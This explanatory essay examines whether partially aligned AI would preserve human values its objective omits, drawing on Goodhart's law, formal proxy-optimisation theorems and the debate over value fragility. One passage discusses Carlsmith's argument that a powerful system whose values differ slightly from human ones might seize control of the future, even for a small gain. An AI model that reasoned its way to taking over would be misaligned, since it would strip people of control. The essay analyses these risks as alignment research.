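# Whether partial value alignment preserves human values that were never specified

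## What is partial value alignment, and what would it mean for the other values to survive?

Value alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act in line with what people value. It is partial when a system pursues some of the things people care about but ignores others, weighs them wrongly, or gets them right only under conditions its makers foresaw. This hardly matters if the system is weak, since people look after whatever it neglects. Researchers disagree about what would happen to the neglected values if the system were powerful enough to rearrange the world around its objective.

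Suppose a city council asks a very capable AI system to run the city, with two goals: better health and higher incomes. No councillor mentions friendship, quiet or old buildings, either because they did not come to mind or because nobody knew how to put a number on them. The residents get clinics and jobs. The council's instruction does not determine whether they will also have friends, quiet nights and an old town thirty years later.

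The instruction is a *specification*, meaning whatever tells a system what to pursue: a written objective, a reward signal, a set of principles or a body of training examples. Friendship, quiet and old buildings are *unspecified values*, things people care about that the specification neither names nor implies. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proposed a formal model that helps define the remaining terms, and later work has built on it. The model describes a state of the world as a list of numbers, one for each *attribute*, meaning a measurable aspect of the world that people care about. The city has five attributes, each with a lower bound, which is the worst it can get, such as no friendships at all or no old buildings standing. The *true value function* takes all five numbers and returns how good the city is by human standards. Nobody can write that function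 down, so the system pursues a *proxy* instead, here a function of health and income alone.

The proxy is what the system actually pursues, which may differ from what was specified. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes two gaps. The formal objective falls short of what its developers intend, and training then produces a model that does not quite pursue that objective. A council that specified all five attributes could still end up with a system that pursues only three.

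Land, money and time are limited. The *feasible set* contains the states of the city that the available resources allow, and it forces choices, because a new ring road gets patients to hospital faster and ends the quiet along its route. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly the system pushes the world towards the states its proxy ranks highest. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, treat it as a number *k* and offer this rule as one example of how it might work:

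$$P_k(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{k\,g(x)}}{\sum_y p(y)\,e^{k\,g(y)}}$$

Here *p(x)* is the probability of state *x* before the system does anything, and *g(x)* is the proxy's value at *x*. At *k* = 0, the probabilities stay the same. As *k* grows, probability concentrates on the states with the highest proxy value.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people use it as a target. When a school teaches to the test, its scores rise but become a worse measure of what the pupils know. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, add that how much the effect matters depends on how much power goes into optimising the measure. The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses the term *proxy failure* for cases where raising the proxy measure eventually lowers true value.

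### Four ways to be partly aligned

Some values are missing from the city's proxy, and the values a proxy omits tend to be those that are hard to measure, not a random sample of everything people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a company whose system recommends posts and videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Because revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, they include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective. The council did much the same when it left out friendships, which, unlike incomes, don't come as numbers.

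Suppose instead that the system knows about all five attributes but trades them off at the wrong rates. For example, it would give up a resident's quiet night for one euro of extra income, when the resident would have asked for fifty. Neth describes how this error can arise innocently when someone knows that two things matter, has no idea how much each matters, and adds them up with equal weights.

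A third possibility is a proxy that is right in familiar situations and wrong elsewhere. Manheim and Garrabrant call one version of this extremal Goodhart. A world where the proxy takes an extreme value may be very unlike the ordinary worlds where people observed how it relates to the goal. For example, higher incomes might go along with more friendship as long as nobody works ninety hours a week. Cross and colleagues give a starker example, in which two trains approach a railway junction and an agent controls its two switches. People rate the four possible settings 0.9 (both trains go straight), 0.7 and 0.4 (only one turns), and 0 (both turn and collide). The agent is perfectly aligned with people on the first three settings, but it rates the collision 1.0.

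Putting those ratings into the rule above, with all four settings equally likely at the start, shows how optimisation pressure amplifies the effect of a rare error. The chance of a collision rises from 25% at *k* = 0 to 31% at *k* = 1 and 70% at *k* = 10, and a collision is almost certain at *k* = 100. This requires no malice, because the mistaken rating is also the highest. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in the online alignment reference Arbital, explains more generally that powerful optimisation of a proxy leads towards the places where the proxy overstates true value.

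Finally, the objective may include all the right values but give some of them very little weight. Mathematically, this is an extreme case of a wrong exchange rate. A small weight does not guarantee that a value survives, although many people hope that a system with immense resources would keep a few old buildings standing if it gave them even slight weight. Cross and colleagues show this with a restaurant agent that buys ingredients and cooks, and whose objective rises with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. One objective that fits this description is maximized by serving as many meals as possible with no customer satisfaction at all. Other ways of combining the values would protect satisfaction, such as a rule that counts the first small amount of each value far more than the rest.

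There is little reason to expect the same answer for all of these cases. A system with no term for quiet can use up the last of it without lowering its proxy score. A system that gives quiet the wrong weight will at least not waste it, since, as Cross and colleagues note, it moves toward states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. The errors also differ in how easy they are to notice. The council could find a missing value by reading the instruction, and a wrong weight by watching which trade-offs the system makes. An error confined to unfamiliar situations may go undetected until the city is in one.

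### What counts as survival

"Would the other values survive?" is also ambiguous. On the weakest standard, a value survives if it stays above its minimum (for example, if some old buildings remain). On a stricter standard, it must be no worse off than it is today. On the most ambitious, it must fare as well as it would in the best reachable future.

Neth gives a numerical example with two attributes, happiness *x* and beauty *y*, whose sum is true value. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit the feasible states to those where 2^*x* + 2^*y* is at most 20. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each, a total of 6.64. If beauty is hard to measure, the proxy might be happiness alone. Maximising the proxy then leads to 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, so beauty fails all three standards.

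Whether total value rises or falls depends on the starting point. True value falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world starts at 3 and 3, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it starts at 2 and 2, even though beauty disappears completely in both cases. Neth defines two measures of lost total value. *Actual proxy loss* is the shortfall against the status quo, and *ideal proxy loss* is the shortfall against the best feasible state. When the world starts at 2 and 2, the actual loss is negative, so the world has improved by that measure, while the ideal loss is about 2.4.

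Most definitions of disaster in the literature also concern total value. Cross and colleagues call a proxy catastrophic when optimising it pushes expected human value to the lowest level the world allows. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, set their threshold at or below "contemporary value", which they think of as the designer's position before anyone deploys an AI. For a power company, that is the value of running the grid as its staff do now. A future could avoid catastrophe by both definitions and still contain no quiet, so a proof that catastrophe is avoidable would not prove that any particular unlisted value survives.

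The three standards do not quite form a ladder, because requiring every value to do at least as well as today can rule out the best future. If Neth's world starts at 2 of happiness and 4 of beauty, which is feasible, the best reachable state still has 3.32 of each, so reaching it means losing some beauty. Residents who thought it over might likewise trade a few old warehouses for a hospital. A decline in one value therefore does not necessarily mean that something has gone wrong.

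The standards also differ in how much one has to know to apply them. A council needs only a measure of quiet to check whether quiet has fallen to its lowest possible level or declined since last year. Checking whether there is as much quiet as there would be in the best reachable future requires the true value function, which nobody can write down.

### Complexity and fragility

Human values are often said to be both complex and fragile. The complexity claim is that no short description captures them. In its technical version, any computer program that ranked possible futures as people would on reflection would have to be very long. The fragility claim is that if a powerful system optimises for a description of human values that is accurate except for a small error or omission, the result is worth little or nothing by the original values. Cross and colleagues credit this use of "fragile"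 to a 2009 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI.

Complexity and fragility are separate claims, and neither implies the other. A photograph of a crowd is complex because it has no short description, but it is still recognisable with a few hundred wrong pixels. A four-digit door code is simple but fragile, since one wrong digit keeps the door shut. Complexity makes a specification likely to leave something out, and fragility makes the omission harmful. If human values are complex but not fragile, the council could forget many things and do little harm.

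Fragility also depends on the optimiser as much as on the values. Marklund and colleagues identify conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes brings about catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe, so the danger in their model comes from competence. A timid city administrator with a small budget might forget the same value and do no harm. They connect the danger to complexity by counting the bits of information that the proxy carries about the designer's real preferences, and argue that a safe objective would need impractically many. Both results assume a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them.

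### Disagreement about what human values are

Researchers do not agree on what a true value function would represent, although it is convenient to have one in a model. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described values. Preferences stood in for values in 82% of the papers, typically as somebody's choice between two answers from a language model, and 87% relied on some form of utility maximisation. The figure for preferences should be discounted somewhat, because the sample was built from citations to four well-known papers on training AI with human feedback and so leaned towards preferences. The lack of definitions looks like a more reliable finding, because McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed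 172 papers from a general research database and similarly reported that definitions of value alignment vary and are often shallow, when papers give one at all.

Part of the disagreement is about what a system should align with. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) draws on the philosopher Iason Gabriel's distinction between instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values, and argues that human values do not define a unique, static target. These can easily differ in the city example. The instruction did not mention old buildings, the councillors may have intended no harm to them, and residents might vote to demolish them and regret it later. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) treats examining where human values come from as a first step towards alignment.

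Whether a short specification leaves anything out depends partly on whether there is one basic value or several. Monists hold that a single value, such as happiness, explains the worth of everything else. If they are right, friendship and quiet matter only as routes to happiness, and a system with a correct and complete measure of happiness would leave nothing out. Pluralists hold that several things are good in themselves. If they are right, a specification that lists only some of those things omits real values. Alignment papers seldom make clear which view they assume. When pairs of annotators on Smart and colleagues' team judged whether a given paper was monist or pluralist, they agreed only 54% of the time. The team also found that 53% of the papers treated values as static. If values change, the unlisted ones include some that no resident holds yet.

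The formal models can accommodate some of this. Neth points out that the true value function may represent moral, aesthetic or prudential value, and that the model doesn't require a unique scale, much as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. But the model assumes there is a correct way to trade friendship against income, which many pluralists would dispute.

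## Why might a single missing value spoil the rest?

The best-known argument that omissions are dangerous does not depend on exchange rates between values. Yudkowsky made it in *Value is Fragile* (2009), an essay that now appears on the website Read the Sequences. He imagines a mind that has nearly everything people care about, takes one value away, and asks whether anyone would want the future that mind would build. Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly like this:

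1. Valuable things exist because some goal system values them and acts to produce them.
2. Most possible goal systems do not share human values, and being intelligent would not make them adopt those values.
3. Human value has several dimensions such that losing just one of them would leave the future nearly worthless.
4. Once a system that lacks one of those dimensions controls the future, nothing remains that wants to bring it back.
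5. So unless a goal system that has inherited human values reliably and in detail shapes the future, the future "will contain almost nothing of worth".

The essay argues for little of this directly. Yudkowsky says the full defence draws on three quarters of his posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, and he mostly assumes readers know them. His examples support the third premise, which matters most for partial alignment. Without it, a system missing one value might build a future that lacked that value but was otherwise fine.

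### The mind that never gets bored

Suppose a mind has almost all human values but no desire for novelty. It would work out the best experience it can create and repeat it until the end of time, across all the space it can reach.

Yudkowsky also imagines a mind that knows which feelings people most enjoy, but not that those feelings are supposed to be about something. It feels as if it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, without having done any of these things. He compares it to an experience machine, the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device that gives people any experience they like while cutting them off from the real world. If the mind had pursued both the feelings and the things they are about, he says, the future would have been good.

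He adds the case of a system that makes real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, though he doesn't know whether such a system is possible. He also says that more than one loss would be fatal, but not every loss. The essay therefore leaves open whether leaving out old buildings or quiet would do much harm to anything else.

Even a very intelligent mind would not find endless repetition pointless unless it already disliked repetition. A system that maximises paperclips picks whichever action leads to the most paperclips. Yudkowsky also doesn't think boredom is so useful that every capable mind must develop it. An agent that doesn't know its best option has reason to try several, but after enough exploring it does better by repeating the best one it has found. Humans also want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, and he regards this as an accident of evolution. He would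 welcome an unfamiliar future, even a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he could not understand, but he points out that this welcome is itself a human value.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, later compared value to a phone number in *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013). Dialling nine of Yudkowsky's ten digits correctly does not connect a caller to someone who is 90% similar to him. This is a stronger claim than the original essay made, because every digit of a phone number is critical, whereas Yudkowsky thought that only some values are. The comparison also leaves out matters of degree, since a system can care about novelty a little but a digit is either right or wrong. MIRI's own version of the boredom case involves a value with the wrong weight rather than a missing one. An alien species shares almost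 all of human value but has a much lower setting for boredom, and it spends most of its computing power replaying one peak experience with slightly different pixel colours.

### Sum or product

How much a missing value costs depends on how values combine. Suppose ten things matter, and let *a*ᵢ be a number between 0 and 1 that says how well a future does on the *i*-th of them. Two simple candidates for the true value function are

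$$V_{\text{sum}}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}a_i \qquad\qquad V_{\text{product}}=\prod_{i=1}^{10}a_i$$

Suppose a future is scored from 0 to 1 in ten respects, and its overall value is either the average or the product of those scores. A future that scores 1 in all ten has a value of 1 either way. If it scores 0 in one respect and 1 in the others, the average is 0.9 and the product is 0. If it scores 0.9 in every respect, the average is still 0.9, but the product is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. So if value is a product, a system can lose most of it by falling slightly short in every respect, even if it omits none.

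Yudkowsky gives no formula for how values combine, so readers have to infer one from his examples. The mind with feelings about nothing is consistent with multiplying them. If the feeling of having helped a friend is worth something only when the friend exists and really was helped, then the feeling is multiplied by the fact, and when the fact is zero, so is the result. But this example persuades only people who already think the feeling alone is worth little. Hedonists, who hold that well-being consists entirely of good and bad experiences, would say that this mind is doing very well.

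The replayed experience is harder to classify. One run of the best possible experience presumably has some value, perhaps a great deal, but the repetition seems worthless. A value function that counted each *distinct* experience once would explain that reaction without multiplying anything. A billion replays would be worth as much as one, or a billionth as much as a billion different experiences of the same quality. That is almost nothing compared with what was possible, but still better than an empty universe.

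Neither case suggests *all* human values multiply. Few people would call a happy, free and curious city worthless because it had no old buildings. Yudkowsky's caveat that only some losses are fatal fits a mixed model better, in which a few critical values multiply the sum of the rest. Suppose consciousness and contact with reality are critical, and together they multiply the average of eight ordinary values. The table gives the share of the best possible value that remains.

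| Shape of value | One ordinary value at zero | One critical value at zero | All ten at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of ten equal parts | 90% | no value is critical | 90% |
| Two critical values times the average of eight others | 87.5% | 0% | 73% |
| Product of ten parts | 0% | 0% | 35% |
| Phone number | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the mixed shape is right, it matters a great deal which values are critical, because forgetting quiet would reduce the total by at most an eighth, while forgetting consciousness could eliminate all of it. The essay names only a few candidates for critical values.

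Other values can survive even when the total is ruined. In the replay future, happiness is as high as it can go, but the future may still be nearly worthless. How values combine determines how bad it would be for quiet to fall to zero, but it doesn't determine whether a system would let that happen.

### How narrow is the target?

Numbers like 35% need a defined scale. As long as no score is zero, a product ranks futures in the same order as a sum of the scores' logarithms, so knowing which of two futures people prefer doesn't settle how much value the worse one has lost. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for the research group Forethought, define the scale using gambles. They count the best future as more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the best future and near-term extinction is better than getting the other for certain. By that definition,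 anyone who says that a world at 90% on everything has only 35% of the possible value should give up the certainty of that world for a 40% chance of perfection and a 60% chance of extinction, which many people would be reluctant to do.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that very good futures are a narrow target. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one, meaning the future humanity would get if things went exceptionally well. They ask how many futures would qualify if humanity survived but made no more effort than today to find and promote the best outcome.

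*No Easy Eutopia* describes a "common-sense utopia" with a hundred billion happy, free people, no war, a restored natural world and very little suffering, and argues that even this world could have a flaw that makes it lose most of its potential value. It might treat digital minds as property, or ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural. It might be far too small, if more good lives make a world better. Or it might consist almost entirely of identical, highly optimised lives, if diversity matters, which is close to Yudkowsky's boredom case. Often no choice is safe on every reasonable moral view. Treating digital minds as property could be a disaster, but so could giving them the vote, if they came to outnumber people and something about human values is distinctively important.

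A toy model illustrates how one flaw could remove so much value. In it, the value of the future is the product of independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, each factor averages 0.5, but the expected value of the future is only about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile has a value of 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile reaches 0.48.

These results depend heavily on multiplying the scores. If 0.48 counts as the best feasible value, only about 1.5% of futures reach half of it. If one averages the same five scores instead, the 99.9th percentile is about 0.87, and 69% of futures reach half of that. The results also depend on the scores being independent. If the five scores always rose and fell together, because a society wise enough to get one issue right tended to get the others right, about 13% of futures would pass the halfway mark even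 with multiplication. Moorhouse and MacAskill support the multiplication mainly with analogies. In one, a person whose life goes well except for severe depression may be closer in well-being to the median person than to the most fortunate. This is plausible, but it fits the mixed shape just as well, since freedom from depression could be critical while a large income is not.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's second argument doesn't rely on the toy model. They call a moral view "fussy" if it counts few futures as mostly great, and "easygoing" if it counts many. Views on which value grows in proportion to resources are fussy, because about 20 billion galaxies are reachable, and an ideal society confined to the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value. Many views that put a ceiling on value are also fussy, but about bad things. Suppose a view caps the total of good things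 and the total of bad things separately. A civilisation spread across every reachable star could then fail to be mostly great if one part in 10²² of its resources, equivalent to one star system, went to something bad. Views that subtract the bad from the good before applying a low ceiling are easygoing. Moorhouse and MacAskill find them hard to believe, partly because adding a single happy star system could then turn a future with a million galaxies of good and a million galaxies of equally weighty bad from worthless to mostly great.

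This supports a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that a future can have a tiny fraction of the best feasible value and still be wonderful in absolute terms. The residents of a happy city might not care that 20 billion galaxies could hold far more value. Moorhouse and MacAskill also don't conclude that a near-best future is unlikely, because people could aim for the narrow target, come to agree about it, or trade with those who disagree.

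A commenter on MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), objected to what the product model implies for action. If value is a product of very many factors, the commenter argued, any improvement still leaves most of them wrong, and even a tenfold gain hardly matters if it only raises the future from a ten-billionth of the best to a billionth. The commenter thought it better to work on the possibility that value is not fragile, and to prevent disasters that would derail a future on course to go well. MacAskill replied that this depends on the number of factors. He agreed with the objection if there are a hundred, but said it might not hold if there are five, since someone could act where society has got all but one right, or improve all of them together. A score of 90% on every factor leaves 59% of the value with five factors and about 0.003% with a hundred,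 but nobody has shown how to count the factors.

### What turns values into outcomes

Katja Grace challenged the claim that value is fragile, partly by pointing to how well machine learning captures complicated things. Reviewing the discussion that followed, the AI researcher Alex Turner defined fragility as how much worse the outcome gets when the motives of whoever shapes the future change slightly, given a starting point and a process that leads from motives to outcomes. He argues that people who debate fragility often leave out the starting point and the process. Two people can agree about what is valuable and still disagree about fragility, because one imagines a single system maximising a fixed description and the other imagines many roughly aligned systems that people keep correcting.

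Turner also notices a gap in the original argument. Yudkowsky's premises may imply that a future without human values in control will not be *optimised* for those values, but concluding that it will contain almost nothing of worth takes a further step. Turner suggests that competition for resources could supply that step, since even a tolerable world by human standards uses matter and energy that would serve most other purposes better if used differently. This argument works well for a system that shares no human values, but it is less convincing for one that shares nearly all of them, because such a system already spends most of its resources on things people want.

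He mentions a mathematical bound that shows when a small error stays small. Let *U* be true value and *R* the proxy, and suppose that they never differ by more than *ε* in any state. If *x* is the truly best state and *y* is the one the system picks because *R* is highest there, then

$$U(x)-U(y)\;\le\;\bigl(R(x)+\varepsilon\bigr)-\bigl(R(y)-\varepsilon\bigr)\;\le\;2\varepsilon$$

The last step holds because *R(x)* cannot exceed *R(y)*. The system loses at most 2*ε* (per time step, in Turner's setting), however hard it optimises.

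Whether a missing value counts as a small error in this sense depends on how the parts of value combine. If value is a sum of ten equal parts and the proxy omits one, a perfect optimiser can lose at most that part, a tenth of the maximum. If value is a product, the proxy can be wrong by the entire range, so the bound offers no protection. For example, the future of the mind that replays one experience gets the maximum proxy score when its true value is 0. Even a sum is safe only if the forgotten part is a small share of the total. In Neth's example, where true value is happiness plus beauty, a system that maximised happiness alone lost more than a third of the best feasible value.

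### The danger from other people

If slight differences in values were enough to ruin a future, the differences between people might be enough too. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith develops this worry in *An even deeper atheism*. The closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for fragility is extremal Goodhart, which isn't specific to machines. Two people's values, like a person's and a machine's, may agree in familiar situations but diverge in extreme ones.

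Some of Carlsmith's friends endorse futures that Yudkowsky uses as warnings, such as one perfect experience on repeat or everyone in experience machines. If they would still endorse them after careful reflection, strong fragility implies that they are, in effect, as dangerous to Yudkowsky as a paperclip maximiser. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, share many values with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. Yet given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would be content to leave it empty. Carlsmith extends the argument to the absurd conclusion that people cannot trust even their own future selves, because reading a book might slightly change their values.

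He doesn't accept that conclusion and doesn't attribute it to Yudkowsky. It could be avoided if people's values would converge after enough reflection, but he calls this a convenient empirical claim that nobody has yet defended. In *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), however, he guesses that small variations on one person would often end up with the same values, and says he would not be surprised if other people's ideal futures were "pretty great" by his own standards. If he is right, either values are less fragile than the slogan suggests or humans have unusually similar values, and only the first would be much reassurance about AI.

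Carlsmith also lists values that are not fragile. Someone who wants at least one paperclip to exist would be satisfied by a paperclip maximiser. People who care mainly about preventing suffering have little to fear from most misguided optimisers, since a universe of staples or rocks would contain no suffering. A system that gives some weight to other people's standards may leave those people reasonably well off even if it doesn't share their values.

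Different values also need not be disastrous because people have never shared a single value function, and they live together partly because nobody gets to rearrange the world alone. Carlsmith therefore treats alignment as partly a problem about the balance of power, though he warns that a balance among many AI systems would not help if all of them were indifferent to people. A commenter on his essay argued that if adding powerful beings with different values always made a person worse off, each of us would be better off living among 800 million people than among 8 billion, and doubted that anyone should believe this. The comparison is weaker for a system that can overpower everyone else, which is the situation Yudkowsky has in mind.

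Carlsmith's other main point is that fragility mostly concerns what a system does with power once it has it, and much less whether it seeks power. Suppose a system could take over the world very easily, and thought that a future run by humans would achieve 99% of what it wanted. It might still take over for the remaining 1%. A system with excellent values could have a similar reason to take over, unless those values included an objection to doing so.

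In Carlsmith's account, fragility matters more to a system's incentives when a takeover would be difficult and risky. A system whose values differ slightly from human ones may regard the future that people would build as nearly worthless, just as people may regard the future it would build. It would then have much to gain from seizing control, even at poor odds. Carlsmith suggests that people could reduce this incentive by credibly committing to share power, so that the system would get an acceptable future without a fight.

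## What does hard optimisation do to values the objective leaves out?

How values combine determines how much a city loses when its last quiet street goes, but whether a powerful system would take that street depends mostly on resources, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model. They prove that, under a few assumptions, the system leaves nothing of the values its objective omits. The proof is short and the paper's reviewers thought it correct, but it is still unclear whether the assumptions hold and whether people would end up worse off overall.

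### Why omitted values fall to their minimum

Besides the attributes, the model has a cost function *C*, which assigns a number to each state of the world. A state is feasible if its cost is at most zero and no attribute is below its lower bound. Cost goes up whenever any attribute goes up, so more quiet always uses something that could have gone to health or income. True value also rises with every attribute. The proxy rises with each attribute it includes and ignores the rest, which makes it a *subset proxy* in Neth's terminology. (A proxy that includes everything but trades it off at the wrong rates, which Cross and colleagues call a tradeoff proxy, is a separate problem.)

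The first theorem concerns a system that keeps raising its proxy until it settles on the highest feasible score. In the state where it settles, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound. To see why, suppose the city has settled with some quiet left. The system could remove a little quiet, which frees some land or money, and spend that on incomes:

$$s' = s-\varepsilon\,e_{\text{quiet}}+\delta\,e_{\text{income}}$$

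Here *s* is the old state, *ε* is the amount of quiet removed, *δ* is the amount of income gained, and each *e* marks the attribute that changes. The new state is feasible if *δ* is small enough, and it scores higher because the proxy counts income but not quiet. So the old state cannot have had the highest score. The same reasoning rules out every state that still has quiet to remove.

This result doesn't depend on the exchange rate. The system would build over the last quiet street for one extra cent of income, however much the residents loved it. So in this model no omitted value survives, even by the weakest standard, under which a value survives if it stays above its minimum.

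Leaving values out of the objective would not have this effect on its own. Marklund and colleagues compare two humanoid robots, neither of which has any information about what its designer wants. One runs an untrained neural network, so it falls over and lies there, which is useless but leaves things as they were. The other is superintelligent and maximises a random reward function, so it does all it can to reach outcomes that may look nothing like the present world.

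Some of the assumptions are stronger than they look. A reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper for the machine learning conference NeurIPS wrote that the result depends heavily on the assumptions about everything strictly increasing. The reviewer restated the theorem as saying, roughly, that if giving up one thing always leaves more room for the others, an optimiser will give up as much of it as possible. Put that way, the conclusion is hardly surprising, and the important question is whether giving up quiet, friendship or clean air always leaves more room for health and income.

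The computer scientist Stuart Russell made an earlier, informal version of the claim, writing that a system whose objective depends on only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". His version is more cautious than the theorem because he wrote "often" and allowed for high extremes as well as low ones. The theorem can specify low extremes only because it assumes that every attribute uses up resources and contributes nothing to the listed ones.

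The theorem is also more general than its setting suggests, because it covers a proxy that people don't value in itself and use only because it tends to accompany something they do value. Neth points out that the proof requires the proxy to rise with each attribute it includes, but doesn't require true value to rise with them. His example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. Its research improves at first, but time is limited, and eventually the department floods journals with variations of the same paper. Originality and significance, which used to accompany publication, decline because they take time that could produce more papers.

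The theorem describes where the system ends up if it has full control and enough time, but not how fast it gets there. Neth notes that any conclusion about speed would require further assumptions about the route. Other forces, such as protests by residents or a recession that stops construction, may also keep the system from getting there. Neth accepts that a lack of control could prevent the worst outcome, but thinks it unwise to rely on that.

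### Does the world end up worse?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves say that driving the omitted attributes to their minimum "may not even be suboptimal". One of Neth's examples shows how this can happen. Suppose that true value is *x* + 2*y*, that *x* + *y* cannot exceed 5, and that neither *x* nor *y* can fall below zero. Maximising a proxy that counts only *y* gives 5 of *y* and no *x*. This is also the best feasible state by the true value function, because a unit of *y* uses up as much of the limit as a unit of *x* and is worth twice as much.

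His example of happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*) has a different result. True value is *x* + *y*, and 2^*x* + 2^*y* can be at most 20. Maximising happiness alone eliminates beauty, which lowers true value if the world started with both at 3 but raises it if both started at 2.

Both starting points leave some resources unused. Suppose the system uses these up before it takes any away from beauty.

| Stage | True value, starting from 3 and 3 | True value, starting from 2 and 2 |
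|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 4 |
| Spare resources spent on happiness | 6.58 | 6 |
| No beauty left | 4.25 | 4.25 |

In both cases the system does good at first, but after that it can gain happiness only by giving up beauty. From the first starting point, each extra unit of happiness initially means losing 1.5 units of beauty, and by the end it means losing 19. The second world ends slightly better off than it began, but it loses most of what it gained earlier. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest revising the proxy as circumstances change. Neth suggests stopping when true value begins to fall, which requires being able to tell when that happens.

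Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell see the same rise and fall in their example of a system that recommends posts and videos. True value is the sum of four attributes (advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being), whose squares can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero, a system that maximises the sum of revenue and engagement ends with about 7.07 of each, for a total of about 14.14. They tried all six pairs of attributes as proxies, and optimisation eventually left the total below its starting value every time.

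To say when this happens in general, they introduce a condition called *compactness*. For every number *u*, the set

$$\{\,s : U(s)\ge u \ \text{ and } \ C(s)\le 0\,\}$$

must be compact, where *U* is true value. For sets like these, compact means that the set includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. In practical terms, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Their second theorem says that compactness holds if and only if omissions can be arbitrarily costly. Choose any level of value, however low, and any proxy that omits something. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising the proxy will eventually push true value down to that level or below it.

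The happiness and beauty example satisfies compactness, so moving the lower bound on beauty can check the theorem. If beauty could fall to −10, meaning a very ugly world, the system would end with 4.32 of happiness and a total of −5.68. Losing those ten extra units of beauty would have added about 0.07 of happiness. With a lower bound of −100, the total would be about −96.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions that guarantee compactness. They define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the true value gained from a small increase in it, divided by the cost of that increase. Roughly, compactness holds if each attribute contributes to value and cost separately, always costs at least some minimum amount per unit, and has a sensitivity that falls as there is more of it. Income plausibly fits this, since an extra euro matters less to a rich city than to a poor one, and the quiet it displaces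 matters more as quiet becomes scarce.

### Neth's objections to compactness

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because, under the second theorem, true value would collapse *if* an omitted attribute could fall far enough, and perhaps it can't. Compactness holds in the happiness and beauty example, but a world that starts with both at 2 ends up better off because beauty cannot go below zero, even though all the beauty is lost. The definition of compactness does not account for lower bounds, so satisfying it cannot show that a real proxy will do harm.

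The condition is also too strong, because it excludes every value function with a worst possible level. Suppose that value can never be less than 0. Then for *u* = 0, the set in the definition contains every state that the cost function allows. This set is unbounded, because lowering a state's attributes only reduces the cost function. If someone thinks that nothing could be worse than an empty universe, their value function fails the condition.

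Yet a limit on badness doesn't stop a proxy from doing harm. Neth maps the total *x* + *y* to a value between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^−(*x*+*y*)). This changes the numbers but not the ranking of any two states. The best state is still the one with 3.32 of each, the system still eliminates beauty, and people who started at 3 and 3 still end up in a state they like less. Compactness held before the change and fails after it, so it can't explain the harm.

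Neth proposes two replacements. One, *Minimal Balance*, requires that in every feasible state with the highest true value, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. Under this condition, optimising the proxy never leads to the best outcome, because by the first theorem the system ends in a state where all omitted attributes are at their minimum. Neth defends the condition by comparing the attributes to people bargaining over a fixed budget, with the omitted ones absent, and argues that a fair settlement would still give the absent people something.

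*Actual Balance* holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. Under this condition, optimising the proxy must eventually make the world worse than it was at the start. Actual Balance implies Minimal Balance, and it separates the two starting points correctly. The best state without beauty is worth 4.25, so the condition holds from 3 and 3, which is worth 6, and fails from 2 and 2, which is worth 4. Neth connects it with Chesterton's fence, the principle that nobody should remove a fence before learning why it is there.

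Actual Balance and Minimal Balance require less agreement about how to measure value. Compactness requires a numerical scale on which the size of differences is meaningful. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states, which can be incomplete, and Minimal Balance requires only knowing which states are best.

These requirements are modest, but the conditions come close to assuming their conclusions. If every world without friendship is worse than today's, and the system is heading for a world without friendship, it obviously makes things worse. The first theorem establishes the second premise, but the first premise is a value judgement that no theorem can establish. That judgement is easy to accept for friendship but harder to accept for old buildings, which some residents would give up for a large enough improvement in health. However, one omitted value like friendship is enough to meet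 the condition, and the old buildings disappear too, because the first theorem applies to everything omitted.

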